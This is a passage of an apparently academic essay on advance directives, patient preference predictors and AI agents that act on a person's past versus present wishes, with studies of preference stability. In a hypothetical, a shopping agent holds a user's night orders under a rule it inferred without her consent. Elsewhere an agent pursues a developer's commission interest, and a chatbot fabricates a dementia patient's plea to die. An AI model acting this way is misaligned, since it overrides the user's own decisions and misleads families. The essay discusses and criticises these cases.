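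Hanna's recovery also suggests that her wish to keep her savings and her job lasted through the mania, as Vogelstein thinks the deranged Jehovah's Witness kept his objection to blood. If so, her doctors are protecting something she still wants. Self-binding directives can therefore appeal to people who reject precedent autonomy altogether, so the directives' success in psychiatry would not show that Margo's directive binds her.

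### When the refusal may be competent

Hanna's directive would do the most good early, when she has lost sleep but has not yet lost much money. At that stage she may still understand her illness, the treatment and the risk of refusing it. If her doctors treat her while she still understands these things, they force treatment on a competent woman who is refusing it. Waiting until she no longer understands them may allow the damage she asked her doctors to prevent.

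Gergel and colleagues describe one proposal to apply a directive whatever the patient's capacity, and others that would base the decision on risk or on her long-term values. Most of their respondents instead seemed to assume that a directive takes effect because the person can no longer decide properly. Few worried that doctors might use it too soon, which Gergel and colleagues interpret as confidence that it is clear when someone reaches that point. But the question was about disagreement "during an episode of illness", which gave respondents little reason to think about the days beforehand, when this may be unclear.

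The Dutch act comes closer to protecting a competent refusal. As a general principle, carers must honour a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless she cannot reasonably assess her interests, her life is in acute danger or she poses a serious risk to others. The explanatory memorandum adds that capacity fluctuates, so a test shows it only at one moment. On this approach, if Hanna is still competent and is endangering only her own savings, she should be able to refuse treatment, even though she once asked for such a refusal to be overruled. That seems right, even if she sometimes loses her savings as a result. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes much further and wants to abolish both involuntary treatment and assessments of capacity, while supporting people's right to plan ahead. Many of the survey's respondents want to use that right to request involuntary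 treatment for themselves.

A refusal can also reflect a real change in Hanna's life. Suppose she gives up teaching and puts her savings into a bakery. Her sister is alarmed, but Hanna is sleeping normally and has been discussing the plan with her bank since the winter. If her directive had listed "sudden career plans" as a warning sign, her sister might now be able to use it to stop her. Sleep is a better sign because others can observe it without judging whether the bakery is a good idea.

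### Blocking purchases after eleven

Ines has the milder problem of regretting much of what she buys late at night. She tells her shopping agent to order nothing over €50 between 11pm and 7am, even if she asks, and adds that she can cancel the rule only during the day. At half past midnight she tells it to buy a pair of boots for €180.

The economist Thomas Schelling called the study of such conflicts "egonomics". According to Schrage, Schelling's 1978 article on the subject treats a person's present and future selves as players in a non-cooperative game, where nothing holds them to an agreement unless one of them arranges for it. For example, a dieter may buy ice cream without wanting to eat it at midnight, then want it when midnight comes. A promise between the two selves is unlikely to hold, so the earlier one does better to change what the later one can do, such as by not keeping ice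 cream in the house. Schelling called such arrangements, which also include hiding one's cigarettes, commitment devices.

Schrage argues that a software agent joins the bargaining between a person's selves, because whatever it does helps one self against another. If it orders the boots, it helps the Ines of half past midnight. More worryingly, an agent without a charter (standing instructions on when to act, object or ask) may pursue whatever the platform was built to maximise. If the agent's developer earns a commission on each sale, the developer becomes a third party to the bargaining, with an interest in Ines buying the boots.

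The agent seems less like a player when it only carries out Ines's rule, because it then has no stake in the result and works more like the empty freezer. Schrage admits that he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics. He also proposes that a self exists only to the extent that it can bind the others. This makes it hard to say that the wrong self won, since winning is what shows that a self exists. He therefore has to rely instead on the conditions under which Ines wrote her charter.

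Under his sample charter, the agent should not treat the latest instruction as automatically superior, but the user may reconsider and reverse earlier commitments. For important decisions, the agent has to ask what has changed in the user's assumptions, aims, constraints or trade-offs. Ines might answer that the boots are nearly sold out. That could be a good reason, but shops also say this to get people to buy late at night.

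It would be simpler for the agent to hold the order until seven and ask Ines again. The words "even if I ask" do not make her rule irrevocable, any more than they did for Parfit's general, and at midnight she is tired but competent. She can reasonably ask her agent only for a delay, so if she still wants the boots at seven, the agent should order them.

### Written rules and inferred ones

Now suppose Ines never wrote a rule. Her agent has a record of 60 orders. She sent back 14 of the 20 she placed after 11pm, and only 4 of the 40 she placed earlier in the day. The agent infers from this that she regrets shopping at night, so it begins to hold her late orders.

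| | Hanna's directive under Dutch law | The rule Ines wrote | The rule the agent inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Hanna, with a professional | Ines | Nobody |
| **Check on her judgment** | Independent doctor | None | None |
| **What sets it off** | Signs she described, then a court's approval | The time and the price | A pattern in her returns |
| **How she withdraws it** | With the same formalities, while competent | By cancelling it during the day | By finding out about it and objecting |
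| **When it lapses** | On a date in the directive | When she cancels it, unless she set a date | When the software revises it |

Ines's written rule has hardly any of Hanna's safeguards. That is tolerable because the agent only declines to place an order, and she can still buy the boots herself on the shop's website. If the agent also controlled her bank card and blocked the payment, it would stop her from buying them, and the missing safeguards would matter much more. The time of night is also a poor sign of bad judgment, since Ines may need a flight at 1am because her father is in hospital. A judge reading Hanna's directive can see when a situation is not the one she had in mind, but Ines's agent will delay the purchase until morning unless someone has given it a way to make exceptions.

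A more serious fault of the inferred rule is that Ines has never decided that her regrets should govern what she can buy at night, though a return rate of 70 per cent may be good evidence that she will regret the boots. Hanna's doctors may ignore her refusal partly because she told them to, but nobody has given the agent such an instruction.

The inference may also be wrong. Ines might order three sizes at night, when she has time to browse, and send two back. The agent can find out by showing her the figures in the daytime and asking whether she wants a rule. If she says yes, the rule is hers, and she can choose the hours, the limit and the exceptions.

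## Patient preference predictors: a model that speaks for the earlier self

Patient preference predictors are programs that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose, so they are tools for substituted judgment. They are meant for patients who cannot be asked, unlike Ines, who can tell her shopping agent whether it has guessed right.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

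### From population data to personal records

Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which people misjudged their family members' treatment preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to help relatives make these judgments. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. The model would use the correlations between characteristics and preferences to estimate what a particular patient would want. It might find, for example, that most young women with S's background would not want tube feeding in her condition.

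Rid and Wendler suggested three roles for the prediction. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could be a "weak default" that holds unless a surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that gives way only if there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Critics objected that such a model uses the wrong sort of information, because even a correct prediction about S would rest on what other women said and not on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, don't accept every version of this objection, but they designed a personalised predictor to meet it. They would fine-tune a language model on S's own e-mails, posts and medical records, and on transcripts of her conversations with doctors if she had agreed to the recordings. They could add her answers to questions about imaginary illnesses, or her choices in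 games where players trade one good against another. Such a model might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue. It would also estimate how strong and how certain her preference was, and how much say she would want her family to have.

### Which earlier self the model represents

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race for Px", in which developers use ever more personal data in the hope of getting closer to a patient's true preferences. But preferences change, so developers also have to decide which point in the patient's life to predict them for. In a later reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say the predictor should identify the preferences that patients most likely held or endorsed "when they were last autonomous".

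The design therefore favours the earlier self. If Margo came to love a life she had once dreaded, a perfect predictor would still reflect the dread, and its developers would count that as a success. Favouring the earlier self does no harm in the case of S, because a patient in a vegetative state has no present wishes to conflict with her old ones.

Training a model on a person's past messages and posts may also fail to capture their current preferences. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if life support saved her. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said the same in messages and posts. Recently she told a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the matter, but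 she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared they would judge her.

Alice had begun to change her mind about life support before the crash. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to predict that she would want it, because her old view appears far more often in her data. Such a model would make the same mistake as the model of Ines's refusals.

As remedies, the 2024 proposal would allow developers to train the model for longer on the more relevant sources and require them to respect requests to leave out material such as social media posts from more than a decade ago. Marchegiani replies that this would not help Alice, whose conflicting statements come from the same period and the same kind of private conversation. Marchegiani also argues that fine-tuning removes dates and context. That seems too strong, since a developer could include the date and recipient in each training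 example. But the model would still have to learn that one confession to a friend can outweigh a hundred messages to the family.

Marchegiani would rather have software search Alice's record and show her own statements for and against treatment, each with its date and source, for her relatives and doctors to weigh. She argues that a predictor is unnecessary when the record contains relevant statements and unhelpful when it doesn't, because the model then relies on what people generally say. But a friend may be able to infer what Alice would want from fifty small remarks, none worth quoting, and a model might do so too. The search tool does let readers see how thin the evidence is. It would also reveal Alice's doubts to the family she had hidden them from, and Marchegiani accepts that it poses a greater risk to privacy than a predictor does.

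Dementia makes it harder to say when the patient was last autonomous, because capacity fades gradually, and for some decisions before others. If developers train the model on everything a patient wrote before she entered a nursing home, they may include messages from after she lost capacity. If they stop at her diagnosis, they may leave out what she wrote during years when she was still competent and learning what the disease was like. Mrs Cornel, the patient in the Dutch euthanasia case, was still competent to revise her directive more than two years after her diagnosis.

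### The Swiss prototype

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first working predictor to use machine learning and reported it in *NEJM AI*. A year earlier, in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), Starke and Jox had argued against the personalised predictor, but they also complained that nobody had tested any such system and said that someone should.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The study trained three models: one used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The third model, which the paper calls "personalised", learned from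 survey data and was not a language model trained on someone's letters.

The team tested the models with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. Average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the participants' answers better than their partners did, and did at least as well as typical surrogates in earlier research.

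That figure should be compared with the accuracy of a much cruder method, which is to answer "yes" for everybody. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that 65.2 per cent of 1,469 people aged 58 and over from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, so this method would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The samples and their weighting differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best model gained only about five percentage points from using information about the individual. A computer that can match or beat a spouse may still be useful, but the result reflects spouses' poor accuracy as much as the computer's skill.

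The same analysis found that only 9.3 per cent of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old given CPR for a cardiac arrest outside hospital is to survive and go home. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. This correlation does not prove that the others would change their minds if told the odds. But many of the answers the prototype learned to predict probably depended on a mistake that a doctor would normally correct before accepting a patient's choice.

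Studies with language models have produced similar or higher figures. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a sample of synthetic patients' choices and had it predict others. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of sample choices, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five to 64 per cent with ten and then levelled off. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement is weaker evidence if people see the system's answer before they give their own. Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by other researchers' work simulating survey respondents from interviews.

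### What such accuracy can validate

Tests like these can show how well a model predicts competent people's answers about imagined emergencies, and whether it does better than a partner or a simple rule. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If doctors attempt CPR on a patient who didn't want it, she may undergo a violent procedure and survive in a state she dreaded, whereas a patient who did want it will die if they withhold it.

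Such tests also can't show that the model is right about S, as Earp and colleagues admit. S may have left no record of her view, doctors can't ask her, and if they stop treatment they can't ask her afterwards. Even if a patient recovers and says the model got her wrong, her doctors can't be sure whether it failed or she changed during the illness. Starke and Jox contrast this with software that diagnoses disease, where doctors can usually find out later whether the answer was correct. They think that decisions at the end of life allow no such check, so the people who make them have to live with the responsibility.

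Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data and compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Unlike tests that compare a model with a single set of survey answers, such a study could reveal whether the model lags behind changes like Alice's.

Earp and colleagues want the personalised predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would actually have chosen differently. She might, for example, have refused an intravenous drug only because she was terrified of needles. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the predictor harder to validate. A test against her stated choice would count the prediction as an error. A test against her deeper values requires somebody to say what those were, and someone who thinks a refusal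 irrational can easily describe it as a lapse.

Even a perfectly accurate predictor would not settle the dispute about precedent autonomy, because Dworkin and Dresser could both accept its prediction and still disagree about whether to treat Margo. Dworkin already stipulates in his version of the case that the earlier Margo did not want treatment, and a perfect model of her would only confirm this.

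### A decision and a forecast

Funer and Hempeler argue that a directive is an act of will, while a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what someone would have decided. They take the point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who describe advance directives as "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative act brings something about, as signing a contract creates an obligation. On this view, Margot Bentley performed such an act when she signed her directive.

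Inheritance law has a similar case. If a man dies without a will, the law divides his estate according to fixed rules, which are partly a guess at what most people would want. The rules may give his house to the person he would have chosen, but he still did not decide who should have it.

Funer and Hempeler also argue that a directive is better evidence, because it records a preference that the patient actually formed. Often it is, but a vague directive from fifteen years ago may be a poorer guide to what a patient wanted last month than a good model trained on her recent letters. The objection is strongest when it depends on the act of deciding, because even a perfectly accurate forecast is not a decision the patient made.

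Proponents of the predictor accept that an explicit directive comes first. Their reply, as Funer and Hempeler report it, is that respect for autonomy "exists on a spectrum". Somebody has to decide about S's feeding tube, and a decision based on her values shows her more respect than one based on her doctor's, even though she didn't make it herself. According to Marchegiani, Earp and colleagues then pointed out that their model draws on the patient's own words and behaviour, and Annoni, a critic, answered that only preferences expressed through a specific act of self-determination would be enough.

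The proponents' reply is convincing for S, who made no decision that anyone could follow. But accuracy cannot be the only thing that determines a place on the spectrum. Suppose a woman signed a clear refusal of artificial ventilation ten years ago and never withdrew it. Her grandchildren have been born since, and a model with an excellent record predicts that by the time she fell ill she would have accepted ventilation. If only accuracy mattered, doctors should follow either the document or the model, whichever was more likely to match her last competent preference, and that might well be the model. Yet the proponents themselves rank the document higher. They can justify that ranking only because she made a decision, which is what Buchanan and Brock maintain. Respect for autonomy may come in degrees, but the proponents' reply still doesn't give the prediction the authority of a directive.

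This matters most when a patient resists. Pope and colleagues argue that a patient with advanced dementia can no longer revoke her directive, but that argument does not support following a prediction, because the patient made no directive to revoke. If she keeps pulling off an oxygen mask that the model predicts she would have wanted, her carers can weigh an estimate of her old preference against her present distress, but they have no earlier decision that might oblige them to continue. For the same reason, no prediction could have replaced Mrs Cornel's written request under Dutch law.

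A person can, however, make a decision about the predictor. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed asking people in advance whether they want one, which data it could use and how much weight its answer should have against their relatives' views. That would meet the objection that patients may care how others infer their wishes as well as whether they infer them correctly. This consent resembles appointing a person to decide on one's behalf. It gives the model's answer more standing, though the patient has approved a method without seeing what it will recommend.

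Families may treat a forecast as a decision anyway. Starke and Jox doubt that relatives would feel free to disregard a system known to predict better than they do. Earp and colleagues want families to be able to decline the predictor and people to remain responsible for the outcome. They also report a reviewer's worry that even an optional tool could make relatives feel obliged to use it, and propose looking for such pressure in small trials first.

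### Static data and poor self-knowledge

Jeffrey Bishop, a philosopher of medicine, objects that a predictor extrapolates in a straight line from static data about the past, and cannot allow for a religious insight or the love of a family, which may transform what someone wants. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on static memories, and can retain much less than a computer. A model could even be more up to date than the patient's relatives or her directive, because it might include messages from her last few weeks. Her relatives may not have been in touch during that time, and her directive may be many years old.

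This is a good answer when incapacity comes suddenly, as it did for S and Alice. In dementia, a patient may live for years after she stops writing anything that a developer could use. A daughter who visits every Sunday also has old memories, but she can see that her mother now likes having the radio on and panics when strangers wash her. The model won't include this information unless someone adds it. Even then, the model is meant to predict the patient's last autonomous preference, so her enjoyment of the radio matters only if it reveals something about what she wanted before.

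Other critics object that people are bad at predicting their own future preferences, so a model trained on their statements will reproduce their mistakes. Earp and colleagues answer that the same argument would count against advance directives, and that the predictor only has to be compared with the methods hospitals already use. But Dworkin's integrity view can defend a directive even if its author was wrong about how dementia would feel. A prediction has no such authority, so if it reproduces a patient's mistaken belief that she would be miserable, the mistake is a strong reason to give the prediction less weight.

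Earp and colleagues say that doctors should certainly ask about the patient's current attitudes if she can express any, because these may be clues to her earlier preferences or deserve consideration "in their own right". If she grows calm whenever a priest visits, for example, that may be a clue that her faith used to matter to her. Considering her attitudes in their own right would give her present self a claim of its own, but Earp and colleagues do not say how strong that claim is.

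The predictor cannot supply that answer, because its target leaves out anything the patient has come to want since she lost capacity. Her carers would have to consider her present condition separately and weigh it against the prediction. Rid and Wendler's strong default would make this difficult. It allows doctors to depart from the prediction if they have compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. Margo's happiness would not be such a reason if "values" means those she held before her illness, since the prediction might match them perfectly.

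### Drafts that the person corrects

A person can also use a model before she loses capacity. Earp and colleagues credit two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, with the idea that the model could draft an advance directive for her to edit and approve. This answers much of the objection about acts of will, because she turns the model's forecast into her own decision by signing it, just as Ines can adopt the rule her shopping agent inferred.

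Funer and Hempeler would rather see developers work on tools that help people express their wishes than on refining predictions further. But campaigns for advance directives have had limited success over several decades. Earp and colleagues also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made patients more likely to receive care in line with their goals. A ready-made draft might persuade more people to start a directive, but it would not help when doctors cannot find the directive or do not follow it.

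The signature is worth more if the person has thought about what she is signing. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Foong and colleagues let 15 people train a prototype agent to make decisions for them. The participants set their preferences and worked through five rounds of medical scenarios, and nine changed at least one preference along the way. One participant lowered two settings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, and later said that the scenarios, unlike a multiple-choice form, had shown how "minute nuances" could change a choice.

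Some participants changed a setting to steer the agent's reasoning, so not every revision was a change of mind. The study was also small, and the emergencies were imaginary. Still, if the participants had approved a draft based on their first settings, most would have signed something they later changed.

Suppose Alice had received such a draft a month before her crash. It would probably have included a wish to stay on life support, which she had often told her family she wanted. She might have crossed this out if she were alone but left it in if her mother were beside her, because she was still hiding her doubts. Earp and colleagues suggest that relatives could help with the review if the patient wants them to, but acknowledge that people may exaggerate their family-oriented or religious values when they plan their care. Alice should therefore have a chance to review the draft in private.

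It would also help to ask her about each situation before showing her the model's answer, since people easily accept a sentence that is already on the page. She could then compare the two answers, and Marchegiani's search tool would let her see the dated messages behind the model's. A good form would ask for her reasons, and ask what her carers should do if she later seemed content with a life she had expected to hate. A model can't easily guess her answer to that question from old e-mails, because she may never have considered it.

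If her messages began to conflict with a clause five years after she signed the document, the software could show her the clause and prompt her to confirm or change it. It should not rewrite the clause on its own, because that would replace her decision with a new forecast.

### Chatbots that imitate a living person

Some bereaved people already talk to "griefbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, consider what would happen if families used the same technology to imitate a living relative with dementia. Their hypothetical "PremorbidBot" would learn from the relative's letters, posts and recordings, and from stories about her, to talk as she did before the illness. Manevich and Haber know of no technology designed for this, though they think some families may already be improvising something similar.

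The bot's purpose would be to comfort the carer, who often grieves for the person the patient used to be while still looking after her. Manevich and Haber think the patient might benefit too, if the bot reminded her carers of what she used to value. But they fear that a carer could come to prefer the bot's company to the patient's.

Margo's son might talk to such a bot in the evenings while she paints in the next room, and one night it might produce the sentence "I never wanted to live like this, please let me go." Manevich and Haber warn that a simulated plea to "end suffering" could influence decisions about care, and that carers might give the former self's voice more weight than the patient's present needs. A preference predictor at least answers a specific question that someone has asked, whereas the bot's plea might come up in casual conversation and might be a fabrication with no basis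 in anything Margo wrote.

The wording makes this worse. A sentence in the first person and the present tense sounds like a request, so the son may feel that he is refusing something his mother has asked for, when he has heard a guess about what she might once have said. Marchegiani makes a similar complaint about predictors that imitate a patient's voice, and points out that the technology doesn't require the imitation. If his mother wrote something similar to her sister in 2009, the bot could instead tell him so and show him the letter. Ines's friends have a milder version of the problem when her assistant turns down their invitations in her usual phrasing, because they assume that she has decided not to come.

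Manevich and Haber propose five conditions for using such a bot responsibly:

- The patient, or a valid surrogate, and the carer have both given informed consent, and someone reviews that consent as their circumstances change.
- The design takes account of the fact that the patient is alive and changing, and gives contact with her priority over contact with the bot.
- Both of them can be shown to benefit.
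- Someone watches for emotional dependency, distortion of the patient's identity and withdrawal from her.
- Access is fair, her data are protected, and it is clear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

This framework is preliminary, and consent may be the hardest condition to meet. Even if Margo had signed a "digital will" allowing her family to simulate her, she might not have foreseen what the technology could do. She might have liked the idea of her grandchildren hearing her stories from a bot but been appalled to learn that it would also give advice about her antibiotics.

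The bot also has no information about Margo's life since the illness began unless somebody adds it, and adding it would make the bot a less faithful imitation of her former self. To find out whether she is frightened of the new night nurse, her son will have to go next door and see how she is.

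## A kidney-allocation study: telling a change of mind from noise

A preference predictor estimates what a patient wanted when she was last autonomous, whereas Ines's delegate has to follow what Ines wants now. It must therefore notice when she changes her mind, but people often answer the same question differently on different days without having changed their minds. If Ines accepts a dinner invitation after months of refusals, she may have begun to want company, or she may just have been in a good mood when she read the message.

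Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this kind of variation in moral choices by asking people up to ten times over two weeks which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In controversial cases, people changed their answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. In the second of the two experiments, they almost never did so when one patient had the obvious claim. When that experiment asked people to confirm each choice, they reversed it in fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated cases. Accidental clicks therefore explain little of the variation, since people confirmed the different answers they gave on different days.

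### The larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with more people and examined how variation in their answers affects AI models trained on them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session presented 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight respects, including child dependants, years of life gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

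Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people would not recognise the pairs. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. One pair of intermediate difficulty compared an obese patient with no dependants, no criminal record and no drinking habit to a patient of normal weight with three dependants, two violent crimes on record and one drink a day.

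The study used two measures of stability. Response stability is the share of times that a person i gave her usual answer to a repeated pair S:

RS(S; i) = (times i chose her usual patient in S) / (times i saw S)

Response stability runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who attended all five sessions saw each repeated pair ten times. If she chose the same patient eight times, her response stability was 0.8, and she departed from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time. Across the six pairs, the average rate of changed answers ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent and was higher for the harder pairs.

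Model stability compares the rules that people seemed to follow. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to a person's 60 answers. They then had the models from two sessions, j and k, choose between thousands of random pairs of patients and calculated

MS(j, k; i) = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.7.

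Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). (It is described as positive in the paper's text, but the coefficient and the graph's caption both show that it is negative.) The trend is more informative than the level of agreement, because sixty answers give only a rough picture of someone's rule, and two models would disagree on some pairs even if she had not changed.

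### Why changed answers may still be noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise. People changed their answers more often when they found the pair difficult, when they used many features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. These patterns suggest that the changes were related to how people were thinking.

But random choice can produce much the same pattern. On the standard model of choice from the first section, a person with fixed preferences picks the option she prefers with probability

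1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

where d is the difference in utility between the two options and β is her reliability. If β · d is about 2.75, she chooses the other patient 6 per cent of the time. If it is about 1.4, she does so 20 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts the most changed answers where the two patients are closest in her estimation, which is what the study found. The rates alone do not show that anyone's values moved.

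Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one participant chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while another alternates between them. Both score 0.5, although the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems never to have settled on a preference. A delegate should therefore keep the dates of a user's choices.

### Four kinds of participant

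Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave them four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with a more complex rule and simplified it in the same way |
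| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, in much the same proportions |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They spread their choices over the most features, and the importance of each kept shifting |

The groups are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Half the participants had to count as unstable on each measure, however stable people were in general. The paper also adds up model stability over consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for absences, people who missed sessions would tend to look unstable. For the last group, the paper reports that the shift in the features' importance rose strongly over time, but it measures this shift as a running total, which can only go up.

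### How well models predicted each group

The researchers next trained three types of model to predict people's choices. Two were small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers and tested on answers outside its training data. With the first type, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The third was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everybody's answers pooled together. GPT-2 reduced the gap to 5 points but made more errors than the individual models in every group. Pooling narrowed the gap mainly by making predictions worse for the stable participants.

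The researchers also tested whether models go out of date by training them on a single session and checking their predictions on later ones. In the least stable group, models trained on session one, three or four made more errors as the number of questions since training increased. For models trained on session two, the rise was not quite statistically significant.

These results can help tell noise from change, at least roughly. Noise should make a model about as wrong straight after training as it is later, whereas a lasting change should make it worse over time. In the paper's regression for models trained on the first session, the initial error is about 24 per cent in the least stable group and 14 per cent in the most stable. When ten times as many questions have passed since training, the error is about 3 points higher in the least stable group and a little over 1 point higher in the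 most stable. Most of the gap between the groups was there from the start, so noise probably mattered more than change over these few days, though people in the least stable group may also have followed rules too complicated to learn from 60 answers.

Applying these figures to a delegate someone has used for years would be risky. The study measured distance from training in questions, not days, and even people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average and about two weeks at most. The participants were laypeople deciding hypothetical cases, so they met no patients and had nothing at stake. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

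### Fatigue or a settled view

The drift towards simpler rules in the first two groups is the hardest result to interpret. Suppose a participant starts by weighing years of life, dependants and time on the waiting list, but by the fifth session considers almost nothing but years of life. By then she has judged up to 300 pairs and may just be tired. If so, Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI should arguably keep to her earlier rule, because she was considering all the information when she followed it.

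But she may also have worked out what she thinks. Psychologists have found that people often form their preferences while choosing, and can start with a complicated rule that they simplify with practice. If so, her later choices express her view better than her earlier ones, and the AI should follow them. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that not knowing why people changed is a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices alone.

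Besides recording choices, the study asked people who completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them. Those in the two groups with stable answers tended to name more features than they had used in their choices. They may have been taking shortcuts while still thinking the other features mattered. A more ordinary explanation is that people like to appear thorough. The difference between groups was also only just significant.

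A delegate's user can drift in the same way. Suppose Ines used to compare trains by price, journey time and number of changes, but for the past two months has always picked the fastest. If she got tired of comparing, she would probably want her delegate to keep doing it for her, since software doesn't get tired. If she has decided that her time is worth the money, a delegate that still weighs the price will book slow trains she no longer wants. She could tell the delegate in one sentence which explanation is right, which the kidney study's participants had little chance to do.

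She could also tell the delegate in advance how to treat such changes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about how their preferences form. Ines might want her delegate to learn from choices she has thought about and to ignore those she makes at the end of a night shift. This would help, but such an instruction can become outdated like any other. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

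### Weighting choices by age

A developer who doesn't want to ask can give recent choices more weight than old ones. Keswani and colleagues cite a training method by Son and others that does this, and think reweighting may suit legitimate changes of preference. Noisy answers instead require training that tolerates errors in the data.

One simple scheme uses a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive decay. A choice that is a months old gets the weight

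w(a) = 2^(−a/h)

where h is the half-life in months. After one half-life, a choice counts for half as much as a new one, and after two for a quarter.

Suppose a user chose option A 40 times twelve months ago and option B 5 times one month ago. The delegate adds up the weights of the choices for each option and picks the option with the larger total.

| Half-life | Total for A | Total for B | Delegate picks |
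|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 × 2^(−12/3) = 2.5 | 5 × 2^(−1/3) ≈ 4.0 | B |
| 12 months | 40 × 2^(−12/12) = 20 | 5 × 2^(−1/12) ≈ 4.7 | A |

The result flips at a half-life of 11/3 months, or about 3.7. The user's choices are the same in both rows, so the half-life alone determines whether her then-self or her now-self prevails. A developer may have set it for all users without thinking of it as a decision about whose wishes count.

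The same formula shows how slowly Ines's delegate would adapt. In the first section's example, 8 weekly acceptances followed 96 weekly refusals, and equal weighting put the chance of another refusal at 92 per cent. With a half-life of 13 weeks, that chance falls to 65 per cent, so the delegate would still expect her to stay in. With a half-life of 4 weeks, it falls to 25 per cent. In general, if the record is long and invitations come at a steady rate, the delegate starts to accept only after she has been accepting for longer than one half-life.

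A short half-life can also mislead a delegate. Once Ines is going out every week, four weeks of flu and refused dinners would bring a delegate with a four-week half-life back to even odds, so it would treat an illness as a change of character. Choosing a half-life therefore means weighing Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' worry about static preferences against the opposite worry about following every mood.

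A developer might choose the half-life that best predicts users' next choices, which is sensible when the differences between choices are noise but does not correct for fatigue. If Ines keeps taking shortcuts because she is tired, the half-life that predicts her best will be one that lets the model learn the shortcuts. A single half-life is also too crude for one person, whose taste in music may change in a season while her views on lending money stay the same for decades. After a sudden event, such as a flatmate moving out, old choices can lose their relevance in a day.

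Age is a poor reason to discount a decision. If Ines wrote a rule about early shifts two years ago, the rule should not drop to a quarter of its original weight because two half-lives have passed. It applies until she revokes it, although its age is a good reason to ask whether she still wants it.

### Measuring a simulation against a person's own consistency

How researchers treat changed answers also affects how accurate a model of a person appears. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. They tested these "generative agents" on a personality test, games played for real money, and questions from the General Social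 Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

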